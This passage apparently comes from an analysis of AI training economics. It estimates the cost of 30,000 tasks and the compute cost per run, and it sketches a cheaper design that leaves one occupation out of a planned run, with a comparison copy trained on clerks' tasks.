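At the usual prices, 30,000 tasks would cost $6 million to $60 million, and by Mechanize's estimate, computing power would add $72 million per training run. A developer that already owns the tasks could do a cheaper version by leaving one occupation out of a run it had planned anyway. It would get only one value of T instead of a trend, and would still have to pay for a comparison copy trained on the clerks' tasks.
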